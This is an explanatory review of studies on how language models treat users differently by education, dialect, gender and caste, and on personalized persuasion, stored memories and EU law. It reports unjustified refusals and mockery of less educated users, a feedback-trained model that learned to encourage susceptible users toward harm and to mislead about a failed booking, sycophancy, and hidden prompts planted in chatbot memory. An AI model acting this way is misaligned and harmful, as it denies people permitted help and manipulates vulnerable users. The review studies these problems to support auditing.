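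A model's answers also vary for reasons unrelated to the user, so the test needs a control. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that small or older models had answered correctly in Standard American English and rewrote them in other dialects. For African American and Singaporean English, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points on one benchmark and 7 to 20 on another. Some of that drop would occur with any rewording, because some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses. Accuracy also fell on the full set of questions, so not all of the drop was due to luck. Rewording the questions in Standard American English without changing their meaning would have shown how much of it was.

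In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 422 open-ended questions whose answers should not depend on who is asking. Before each question they placed either a user attribute, such as age or disability, or one of two controls, which were meaningless filler and a major life event such as a bereavement. Another model sorted each step of the reasoning by the kind of value it appealed to, and the researchers measured how far the sequence of values had moved from the one produced without any prefix. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, filler increased this distance by 11%, which was not significant, and life events increased it by 78%, so the measure detects a change that ought to matter without responding significantly to noise.

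The effect of user attributes fell between the two. In all four models, every attribute changed the reasoning significantly more than filler did. The final answers often remained plausible, so Fang and colleagues treat the changes as warning signs to follow up, not as proof of harm.

### Targeted underperformance in 2024 models

Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran the best-known counterfactual test on education and origin, though its models date from early 2024 and its figures are out of date. They placed a short first-person biography before each of 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. They told GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B to choose one of the listed answers, ran each experiment four times, and repeated the questions without a biography as a control.

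The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country. GPT-4 wrote many of them when asked for someone "very educated" or "very uneducated", with poor English where needed. The researchers adapted real profiles of doctoral students for the highly educated people from the United States, Iran and China. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers. Less educated non-native speakers fared worst overall.

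To isolate the effect of education, Poole-Dayan and colleagues then wrote pairs of biographies with very similar language and identical hobbies. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
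| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's results on science questions are the most troubling. Its accuracy was about the same for the educated American and the educated Iranian, but it was 2.4 points lower for the less educated American and 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed. Adding any of the biographies lowered Llama's accuracy on SciQ by at least 11 points, and the drop was nearly as large for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian, so it seems to come more from the distraction of added text than from bias against particular users.

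The size of Claude's drop in accuracy also depended on the biography. With another set of biographies, it answered about 80% of the science questions correctly for less educated Iranians, 83–85% for less educated Chinese users and 92% for less educated Americans. With so few biographies per group, the test cannot fully separate the effect of a trait from the effect of other details in the biography.

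Some of the lost accuracy came from refusals, which counted as incorrect answers. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions without a biography and 3.0% of those from less educated Americans. GPT-4 and Llama refused questions from these foreign users slightly less often than questions without a biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users. The figure was under 1% for highly educated users and for the other models.

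In the 2024 version of their paper, Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote a refusal in which Claude called a question too technical for someone from a "small village" and said it did not want to mislead the user. Claude had answered the same question correctly for other users. The researchers suspect that training contributes to such refusals, because human raters may reward a model for withholding an answer that could misinform someone.

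Chatbots with memory add stored facts about the user to later conversations, so the setup is closer to real use than it may seem, even though few people introduce themselves before asking a science question. The researchers acknowledge that biographies written by a language model tend toward caricature.

### Tests on newer models

In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) put a one-sentence description of the user before factual questions. They found that irrelevant descriptions harmed the accuracy of later models less. With an irrelevant description, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions fell from 87.6% to 60.0%, while the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed close to 92.5%. In one failure, a model refused to name the country whose parliament is called the Vouli because the description said the user was a safecracker, and it lectured the user about illegal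 activities.

A short instruction to act as an objective question-answering assistant made most models more consistent. Even with this instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 48.5% of difficult science questions correctly for users described as having a basic reading level and 53.8% for advanced readers. On obscure factual questions, also with the instruction, its accuracy fell from 31.5% to 14.5% for users described as credulous. It fell almost as far for users described as skeptical, so a large effect doesn't necessarily indicate bias against people who seem less capable.

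The wording of a question can affect accuracy more than a biography of the user does. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.2 answered 85.7% of a broad collection of exam questions correctly in standard English. When the questions imitated the English of native speakers of seven other languages, accuracy ranged from 68.8% for Arabic to 73.7% for French. Typing errors in otherwise standard English lowered accuracy by at most five percentage points.

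A drop of 12 to 17 points is surprisingly large for such a capable model. Part of it may come from the conversion, since changing one technical term can make an exam question unanswerable. Researchers need to check for this. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), for example, tested whether questions lost information when they were converted into African American English. The most direct check is to have people answer the converted questions.

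Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, measured a smaller effect on ordinary writing requests. They had a language model translate real Chinese requests into English at four levels of proficiency in each of five dimensions, such as vocabulary and organization. They collected answers to 5,000 versions from 34 open models. Each one-level increase in a dimension was associated with answers scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point quality scale, compared with about 0.21 points for a tenfold increase in model size.

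One of the two most influential dimensions was content, which includes how fully the writer develops an idea. Some of the weaker requests may therefore have given the models less information, and a worse answer to a vaguer request is not necessarily unfair.

Some audits find little difference between groups. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), a test of open models answering library users, found no systematic differences in wording by race or ethnicity. The only difference by sex was in one model's greetings. The paper also cites an OpenAI study in which the quality of GPT-4o-mini's answers did not differ significantly between names associated with different genders or races. According to the library audit, similar wording does not prove equal service. Names are also a weak cue, and a model whose answers don't vary with names may still respond differently to poor English.

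### Stereotypes drawn from food and hobbies

A model can also attribute a trait to someone who has given no biography and writes standard English. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) uses 14,000 conversations built from templates in which a user asks for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. In some, the items match a stereotype about an age group, gender, race or social class. The paper tests three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and uses linear probes to look for signs of the user's group in their activations.

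After six rounds of stereotypically Asian items, the probe labeled the user as Asian in 98.8% of Gemma's conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral items. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. As in the age experiments with Llama, the probe may partly be detecting the topic. But some answers also changed. When asked for a story about the user at a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

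Stating an identity did not always prevent this. When users introduced themselves as white or non-binary and then mentioned items associated with another group, Gemma's probe favored the stereotyped group. Llama's probe assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of such conversations.

As with age, direct questions revealed little. When the user asked "What is my race?" or something similar, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time, so an auditor has to examine answers to ordinary requests. Neplenbroek and colleagues could correct most errors about a stated identity by pushing the models' activations toward that identity. When the user had stated no identity, pushing the activations toward "no information" failed, and the stereotyped group came up even more often in answers to indirect questions.

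### Form and substance in medical advice

Two users can get different answers without either being treated unfairly. Akpinar and colleagues argue that a model may adapt its phrasing and complexity to the user but should keep the facts the same. The principle extends beyond facts. Vocabulary, length and examples can vary with the reader, but warnings, available options, willingness to answer and political slant should vary only for a reason that the developer can state. For example, a 70-year-old starting an exercise plan may need a warning that a 20-year-old does not, but it is hard to think of a reason to give people fewer warnings about drug interactions because they write plainly.

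Whether a difference in style makes an answer worse depends on the task. Zhou and colleagues found that models did not copy users' spelling mistakes but did mirror weak vocabulary and organization. This mirroring may help in an explanation, but it makes a job application letter worse because the user asked for good prose. Tone is also a matter of style, but mockery is unacceptable for any user. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found that GPT-4 and Llama gave equal access to career advice across identities, but that their answers differed in features such as hedging and politeness. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed these differences.

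Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, applied a similar distinction to medical advice. They wrote 4,320 English and Chinese versions of 60 low-risk questions, such as who can receive the HPV vaccine. They varied formality separately from health literacy, which they signaled through medical terminology and clear structure. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B answered every version.

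A language model then scored each answer from 1 to 5, where higher is worse, against a list of required content for that question. An answer scored worse for omitting thresholds, risks or next steps, but not for using plain language. On a sample of 230 answers, the model's scores for lost substance, completeness and practical guidance matched human scores exactly 73–83% of the time and almost never differed by more than one point.

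The models answered every question, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in the sample. But answers to questions that signaled low health literacy had less substance (by 0.117 points on average), were less complete (by 0.099) and gave less practical guidance (by 0.078). Informal wording had almost no effect on substance. The models therefore seem to have reacted to signs of limited knowledge rather than to a casual tone.

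These effects are small. The best and worst models differed by 0.79 points in lost substance, so someone with low health literacy would gain far more from switching from Llama to DeepSeek than from sounding like a doctor. But the literacy gap was in the same direction in all five models and both languages.

Xu and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to keep the medical content the same and change only the wording. It improved the substance score by 0.184 points for Claude and 0.128 for Qwen but made DeepSeek's slightly worse. These are averages over all versions of the questions. The gap between groups closes only if people with low health literacy gain more than everyone else, so a developer who uses such a prompt has to measure each group separately.

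### Financial advice to Indian personas

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) tested for both kinds of failure together. Mahajan asked GPT-4o, an older model, for the same financial advice for fictional Indians who differed in gender, age, education, employment, location, caste and district. The dataset contains 31,734 answers. GPT-4o also had to estimate each person's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after the advice. The table adds these estimates together, in thousands of rupees, for the part of the test that did not mention caste or district.

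| Estimated total resources | Women | Men | Men's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean before advice | 165.4 | 264.7 | 60.1% |
| Mean after advice | 263.6 | 386.9 | 46.8% |
| Median before advice | 25 | 27 | 8% |
| Median after advice | 100 | 120 | 20% |

The means exaggerate the typical gap because GPT-4o assigned very large sums to some older personas. They also include a gap that existed before any advice. The average difference after the advice was 123,300 rupees, of which 99,300 came from GPT-4o's assumption that men started out richer. The gap is therefore mostly a labeling error, made when GPT-4o estimated the users' wealth itself. A cleaner test of the advice would give every persona the same income and savings.

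The advice itself seems to have differed too. In a second language model's comparison of the answers, women more often received suggestions such as emergency funds, self-help groups and work from home, while men more often received suggestions about investing and starting a business. Human reviewers checked a sample of 200 of the model's assessments and agreed with 97% of them. Simple keyword counts showed little difference between the sexes.

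The average gap in starting resources fell from 60.1% to 2.5% when the persona's district was named. Mahajan infers that GPT-4o relies more on gender when it lacks geographic information. But every persona in the district test was 25, while those in the other test were 18 to 70. Among the 25-year-olds, the median gap was zero even without a district. The difference in age could therefore explain much of the change.

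Caste also affected the estimates. After the advice, people in the General category, who belong to none of the officially disadvantaged groups, had on average 114,000 rupees more than members of Scheduled Castes and 113,100 more than members of Scheduled Tribes. GPT-4o mentioned government schemes to 34% of people in the General category and 74% of members of Scheduled Tribes. This gap could be justified for schemes reserved for certain groups, but the keywords Mahajan counted include programs open to everyone, such as Jan Dhan bank accounts.

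Warnings about risk appeared in 57.3% of answers to people in the General category and 51.7% of answers to people in Scheduled Tribes, even though risky investments came up almost equally often (49.9% and 48.6%). These figures come from keyword counts, which are a crude measure, but the difference is in the content of the answers and has no obvious reason.

### A checklist for auditors

An auditor can use yes-or-no questions to tell whether two answers differ in substance or only in form. In the invented example below, the auditor writes 100 requests in two versions with the same meaning, one that sounds expert and one in plain language, and scores both answers. The two middle columns show, for each question, the number of requests for which only one version got a satisfactory answer.

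| Does the answer ... | Only the expert-sounding version | Only the plain version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| address the request? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| give the key facts correctly? | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| include every warning that applies? | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| name the main options? | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| give a usable next step? | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| avoid mockery and unfounded assumptions? | 4 | 2 | 2 |

On these mismatched pairs, McNemar's test gives (19 − 5)² / (19 + 5) ≈ 8.2 for warnings and about 3.9 for options. The threshold for a single test at the usual 5% level is 3.84, but testing six items makes a false alarm more likely, and a standard correction raises the threshold to about 7. The difference in missing warnings is therefore clear, but the difference in missing options needs to be checked on a larger sample.

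The auditor should also send the expert-sounding version twice. If warnings differ between those two runs in 11 cases, with six appearing only in the first run and five only in the second, then answers vary by chance without favoring either run. The table's split of 19 to five is much less even.

The next step is to read the mismatched pairs and write down any legitimate reason for the difference. The reason should follow from something relevant in the request, and the developer should be willing to tell it to the user. For example, a mention of kidney disease could justify a different answer, but the impression that the user sounded uneducated could not. The report should describe vocabulary, reading level and length without scoring them.

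The scorers should not see which version of the request produced an answer. If a language model does the scoring, the auditor has to compare its scores with human scores, especially for plainly worded answers. A model that rates some people as less educated because of their dialect might also rate a simple explanation as less complete when nothing is missing.

### When identical answers are unequal

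A company could pass any counterfactual test by sending everyone the same text, but identical answers also fail some users. If a nurse and a worried parent get the same explanation full of medical terms, only the nurse may be able to act on it. Students in Park and colleagues' study preferred answers written for their level. A rule against all differences would remove that benefit, mostly harming people who need plainer language.

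This is a good argument against audits that measure how closely two texts match. Mahajan, for example, reports an average similarity of 0.44 between the answers to men and women, on a scale where 1 means the same mix of words. A low score could reflect worse advice, better adaptation or ordinary random variation. The objection is weaker against the checklist, which lets the wording vary, but even a complete answer is of little use to someone who cannot follow it.

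The fairest comparison is therefore between what people understand and can do after reading their answers. Suppose that an auditor asks readers when a symptom would require a doctor, and finds these percentages of correct replies:

| Answers | Readers with high health literacy | Readers with low health literacy |
|---|---|---|
| The same technical text for everyone | 90% | 60% |
| Plainer text for low literacy, same content | 90% | 80% |
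| Plainer text for low literacy, warning left out | 90% | 45% |

Comparing the texts would make the first policy look best, although the second serves people better. It would also make the second and third look similarly unequal, although the second helps readers with low health literacy and the third harms them.

Such a test requires real participants from each group, randomly assigned to the different answers. The questions must cover everything on the checklist, because an answer that left out everything but the main fact would still score well if the test covered only that fact. The auditor should report each group's result as well as the gap between groups, since a company could close the gap by giving worse answers to the group that does better.

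The main studies do not yet provide this evidence. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not measure effects on actual users, and Xu and colleagues did not test comprehension or set a threshold at which missing information becomes harmful. Testing comprehension costs far more than scoring texts, so an auditor might use the checklist for most topics and recruit participants for those where a misunderstanding could injure someone or cost them their savings.

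## Manipulation, stored profiles and the law

An answer can be clear and complete enough to pass every test of equal treatment and still serve somebody other than the user. Suppose a bank's chatbot correctly labels three customers who ask about a loan, then uses each label to choose the approach most likely to sell it. It doesn't mention the arrangement fee to the novice, who is unlikely to ask about it. It warns the anxious customer that the offer might end tonight. It flatters the customer who is proud of his expertise by telling him that someone with his experience will see the value at once.

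### Where adjustment ends and manipulation begins

Tailoring is manipulative if the content was selected because it steers people with a certain trait toward a belief or action, and if it works by making them less able to weigh the reasons for and against. Ordinary adjustment of difficulty meets neither condition. For example, a chatbot that explains to a novice that an annual percentage rate includes fees helps him decide without steering him toward a particular choice.

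A practical test for manipulation is to imagine telling the user what the system did and why. Some people might be annoyed to hear "I used plainer words because you seem new to this," but the plainer answer would still work for them. If the system said "I left out the fee because people like you don't ask about it," the user would no longer buy.

Under this definition, a charity that gives a nurse true and relevant facts about hospitals is persuading her, not manipulating her. The definition also covers manipulation that nobody planned, which can happen when training selects a harmful reply because users reward it.

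### The same label with different goals

How a system uses an expertise label depends on what its developer wants to increase. Copilot users were generally more satisfied with expert answers, whatever their own level. But Palta and colleagues also measured engagement by counting the words users wrote. That measure favored matching the assistant's level to the user's, because users at each level tended to write more when the two were similar. Novices and beginners wrote relatively more to an assistant that the judge had labeled a novice or beginner.

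A developer who wanted satisfied novices would therefore give them expert answers, while one who wanted long conversations would give them answers they liked less. People may write more because they are interested or because the first answer didn't help, and a system that maximizes how much they write would reward both. Like the satisfaction results, these are correlations that rely on the judge's labels, but they show that "adapting to the user" can mean different things depending on the developer's goal.

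Advertising adds another party with its own goal. OpenAI's advertising pilot passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026).

### How much personal information adds to persuasion

Knowing someone's traits helps a manipulator only if it makes messages more effective, and early results suggested that it does. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 people, in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to a person's psychological profile were more influential than unmatched ones.

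The best-known evidence is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated social and political questions with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and GPT-4 was instructed to use these details to persuade. The odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side after the debate were 81.2% higher with an informed GPT-4 than with an uninformed human. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which could have been chance. Human opponents were not detectably more persuasive with the information.

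Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the effect of personal information. The ratio of their odds is 1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49, an increase of 49%. The original article called this difference significant (P = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error and a corrected value of P = 0.07. The 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 2.9% to an increase of 127.6%. If one version was more persuasive than the other in a given comparison, it would be the informed one about 60% of the time, but the data fit anything from 49% to 69%. The experiment shows that an informed GPT-4 was more persuasive than people, but doesn't establish that the information was the reason.

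The three experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 76,977 participants in the UK, enough to measure much smaller effects. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 models. Some models received a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. Others had also been trained with data on people's demographics and politics. The table compares the average gain from personalization with the gains from other changes.

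| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A prompt to supply facts and evidence, compared with a basic persuasive prompt | 2.29 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a fixed message | 2.94 |

No method of personalization increased persuasion by more than one point in any of the experiments. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so a chatbot can mislead people effectively without knowing anything about them.

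The two studies are compatible. Salvi and colleagues had about 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, too few to tell a small benefit from a large one or from none. Hackenburg and colleagues' more precise estimate suggests a small benefit, at least for political opinions and the kinds of information they tested.

One likely reason for the small effect is that even an "unpersonalized" chatbot responds to what the user writes. If someone objects to a policy because of its cost, the chatbot can answer that objection without a profile. These experiments measure only what a profile adds to such a conversation, so they probably understate how much information about the user contributes overall.

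### Experiments that isolate tailoring

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) kept the arguments fixed and changed only their presentation. 407 people read about a fictional flood barrier and an expert recommendation to set aside a risk budget. GPT-5.4 then argued against the recommendation. For some participants, it announced that it would explain the arguments with analogies from their job, studies or hobbies, and then did so. For half of the participants, it used a warm tone with praise and emojis.

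The plain, neutral version was the most persuasive. Confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less on a 100-point scale with tailoring alone or warmth alone than with the plain version. Combining the two was about as persuasive as the plain version. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies may have diluted the arguments, because they added about 21 words unrelated to the budget. The effects of tailoring alone and warmth alone were no longer significant after adjustment for length and readability.

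Participants' decisions hardly depended on which version of the assistant they used. With each version, 54–60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. Most of them therefore deferred even to a chatbot that knew nothing about them or made no use of what it knew. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap between attitudes and actions in research on charitable giving, where changes in a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

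This experiment tests a fairly superficial kind of tailoring. A manipulator would use the label to choose which argument to make and which facts to omit, and probably wouldn't announce it. Yazan and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about studies without a proper control. In three political experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues, personalization looked like the most effective strategy, but a fourth experiment that included an unpersonalized chatbot found no significant difference.

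Wrong labels can make tailoring backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, while correctly matched appeals beat generic ones in only one of two studies. If a wrong match does as much harm as a correct match does good, a judge that is right 60% of the time delivers a fifth of the benefit of a perfect one (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2). Many judges' weak accuracy may therefore give users some protection, but it is unreliable because better judges would remove it.

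Most of these experiments involve a single conversation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who discussed relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another had a profile from a long survey, and a third had neither. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, equally in all three groups. Personalization also made no difference to how many of the AI's impossible suggestions participants accepted in a final task.

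The researchers found some hints of an effect in analyses they had not planned in advance. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more plausible suggestions, and the number of personal details they revealed grew faster. If the second result holds up, memory could reinforce itself, because people would give the chatbot more details to store. But the effects were small, and the researchers did not correct these analyses for the number of outcomes tested. The chatbots were also instructed to personalize their advice appropriately, so the study provides little evidence about systems that try to exploit users' information.

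### Training that singles out susceptible users

A small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how a model can learn to cause such harm without anyone asking it to. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model with ordinary safety training, and repeated three steps:

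1. The model replied to simulated users, whom other language models played.
2. The simulated users gave some replies a thumbs up and others a thumbs down.
3. A training method called KTO made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely.

In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a small group, whose background described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. When Williams and colleagues gave the model two cases that differed only in the user's character, it encouraged one user and cautioned the other.

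The model itself picked up the cues in the text, without a separate judge, because they predicted which reply would earn approval. The result also held when the background did not explicitly describe the users as gullible, so deleting a "gullible" label from a database would not have prevented it.

In another setting, users asked the model whether to try something risky, such as smoking. The model learned to stop mentioning the negative consequences because users who went ahead gave better feedback afterward. This meets both conditions for manipulation, although no developer chose the omission.

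Ordinary tests easily miss behavior this selective. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a model gives harmful replies to 75% of them and to nobody else. Only 1.5% of all replies are then harmful, and a random sample of 100 conversations will include about two susceptible users. The model that Williams and colleagues trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A counterfactual test that changes the user's apparent vulnerability is much more likely to reveal the problem.

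Attempts to prevent manipulation had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harm. Filtering out conversations that another model classified as harmful worked better in the therapy setting. But in a setting where a booking tool failed, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that the booking had succeeded, and the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

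These users were simulated and had conspicuous traits, and a real person's susceptibility is harder to detect. Later evidence gives more support to the claim that user ratings reward flattery than to the claim that models learn to target susceptible users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and later said a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. According to CJR, a 2026 paper in *Science* found that people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to return to the models that gave them. Neither case shows a commercial chatbot learning to single out its most vulnerable users. But a company that trains on user ratings has a reason to test for this, and to compare ratings and harmful replies across groups of users instead of only on average.

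### Election answers with memory on and off

Many chatbots now store information about users and draw on it in later conversations. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested how this affects political answers just before the November 2026 US midterm elections. Their preliminary results, reported in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), cover 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races.

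The participants installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts, so the chatbot had their real histories. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. The repeats were a control for how much two answers differ by chance.

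Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican side) without being told whether memory was on. The gap in slant between an answer with memory and one without it was 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) larger than the gap between two answers without memory. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party.

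The slant was subtle. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The differences seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, and CITP found no substantial differences in tone or sources. The analysis is still changing. In an earlier version of its post, quoted in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), CITP reported that answers with memory cited government websites slightly less often and were 3% shorter.

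Because the design compares two kinds of answer, an AI judge's lean toward one party would affect both ratings equally and cancel out. The comparison would not cancel the error if the judge mistook personal details for slant, for example by treating a mention of the user's union job as pro-Democratic. Having people rate a sample of the answers with such details removed would help rule this out.

The average shift of about 0.08 points also doesn't show who is affected. Every answer could have moved a little, or one in twelve could have moved by a full point. The audit doesn't show that ChatGPT inferred anyone's party and tried to please them, either. Someone who has often discussed factory work may get more about steel tariffs, which is relevant to them but may also favor one side. CITP did not measure opinions or votes, so the effect on the election is unknown.

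CITP notes that even with memory off, the model can often see a user's full name, approximate location and usage data. The audit may therefore understate the total effect of personalization.

### What ChatGPT remembered about 80 people

Programs could infer private traits from people's online activity long before chatbots had memories. Salvi and colleagues list studies that did so from Facebook likes, status updates and messages, and from Reddit and Twitter posts. A chatbot receives much more revealing text, because people describe their problems to it. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) point out that ChatGPT infers demographic information and retains users' opinions and preferences through its memory and custom instructions.

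In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a paper for the ACM Web Conference, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly from Europe and the United States. The participants had used their right under EU data protection law to obtain copies of their histories, then donated them. Of the 80 histories, 65 contained memory entries, 2,050 in total.

Dash and colleagues found an explicit request to remember or forget something behind only 84 entries, or 4%. ChatGPT apparently created the other 96% without being asked. The researchers searched for expressions such as "remember", "note that" and "save", so they may have missed requests worded differently. Thirty of the 65 people wrote mainly in languages other than English, which could have led to more missed requests. Still, the true share of requested entries would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion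 that ChatGPT usually stored information without being asked.

GPT-4o then labeled the contents and found psychological information, including desires, intentions, emotions and beliefs, in 52% of entries. The category is broad, and 73% of these entries contained a desire, which could be any preference or goal. But some entries were intimate. One recorded a fear of failure over career decisions, and another recorded that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. This resembles the dependence that Williams and colleagues' model learned to exploit.

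GPT-4o also labeled 28% of entries as personal data and 7% as special-category data, which includes health, religion and political opinions. CJR describes the 28% as sensitive data, but only the 7% is in the specially protected category. At least one special-category entry appeared for 54% of participants, and health information appeared for 35%. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to store sensitive information unless the user asks. Seven percent of the 2,050 entries is about 144, so even if all 84 explicit requests had concerned sensitive information, about 60 of these entries would have had no detected request.

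The figures of 28% for personal data and 7% for special-category data are rough estimates. On a sample of 100 English entries, two human readers agreed with each other 88% of the time, but they agreed with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. If the readers found the two kinds of data as often as GPT-4o did, a program that always answered "no" would agree with them 72% of the time on personal data and 93% on special-category data. Its average of 82.5% would be higher than GPT-4o's. The labels for psychological content are more trustworthy, because GPT-4o agreed with the readers on those 93% of the time.

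GPT-4o rated 77% of the entries as direct statements or paraphrases of the user's words and another 14% as following logically from them. It rated 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported, though some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that it could not access. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT stored that the user liked Nirvana. That guess is probably right and does no harm. The same kind of inference from a question about debt or depression could be wrong, especially if the user was asking about a friend, and could stay in the user's profile for months.

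Outsiders can also try to write to this memory. CJR reports that Microsoft researchers found more than 50 hidden prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which 31 companies used to tell chatbots to remember them as trusted sources or recommend their products first. A user who later asked for neutral advice would have no reason to suspect that a company had influenced the answer.

### What European law says

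Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned two practices that bear directly on manipulation through trait labels. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits distorting people's behavior by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

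The bans cover distortion whether it is a system's objective or only its effect. If a company's chatbot had learned to encourage dependent users, the company could therefore not defend itself solely by saying that nobody had planned it, though lawyers could still argue over the word "purposefully".

Being a novice is not one of the vulnerabilities listed in Article 5(1)(b). A lender that hid fees from financial novices might fall under the first ban, or under the second if it exploited their poverty. Steering novices toward a slightly worse phone contract would probably not cause enough harm for either ban to apply, but EU consumer law also prohibits misleading omissions. Explaining a loan to a novice in plain words violates none of these rules.

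Emotion labels have their own rules, which depend on the evidence the judge uses. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, and it bans inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 treat the way a person types as biometric data, but not the content of what they write. The ban would therefore cover a university that labeled students as frustrated based on their pauses and backspaces, but not one that relied only on their words. ExPerT uses typing rhythm to infer expertise, which is not an emotion, but a developer who added a frustration label to such a system for use in schools would violate the ban.

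The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not anyone manipulates the user. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. That covers almost every memory entry linked to an account, even one recording that the user likes Nirvana, so GPT-4o's figure of 28% is much too low under the legal definition. The GDPR defines profiling as any automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their interests, health or behavior. Labeling an identifiable user as a novice fits that definition, even if the label is wrong.

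Profiling is legal if the company has a valid legal basis and tells people about it. Users can obtain a copy of their data, have inaccurate data corrected and, in many circumstances, have data deleted. They can object to profiling that a company justifies by its legitimate interests, and they can always stop profiling for direct marketing. Special-category data needs a stronger justification, such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection extends to data that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly, so a company that infers a user's illness needs the stronger justification too.

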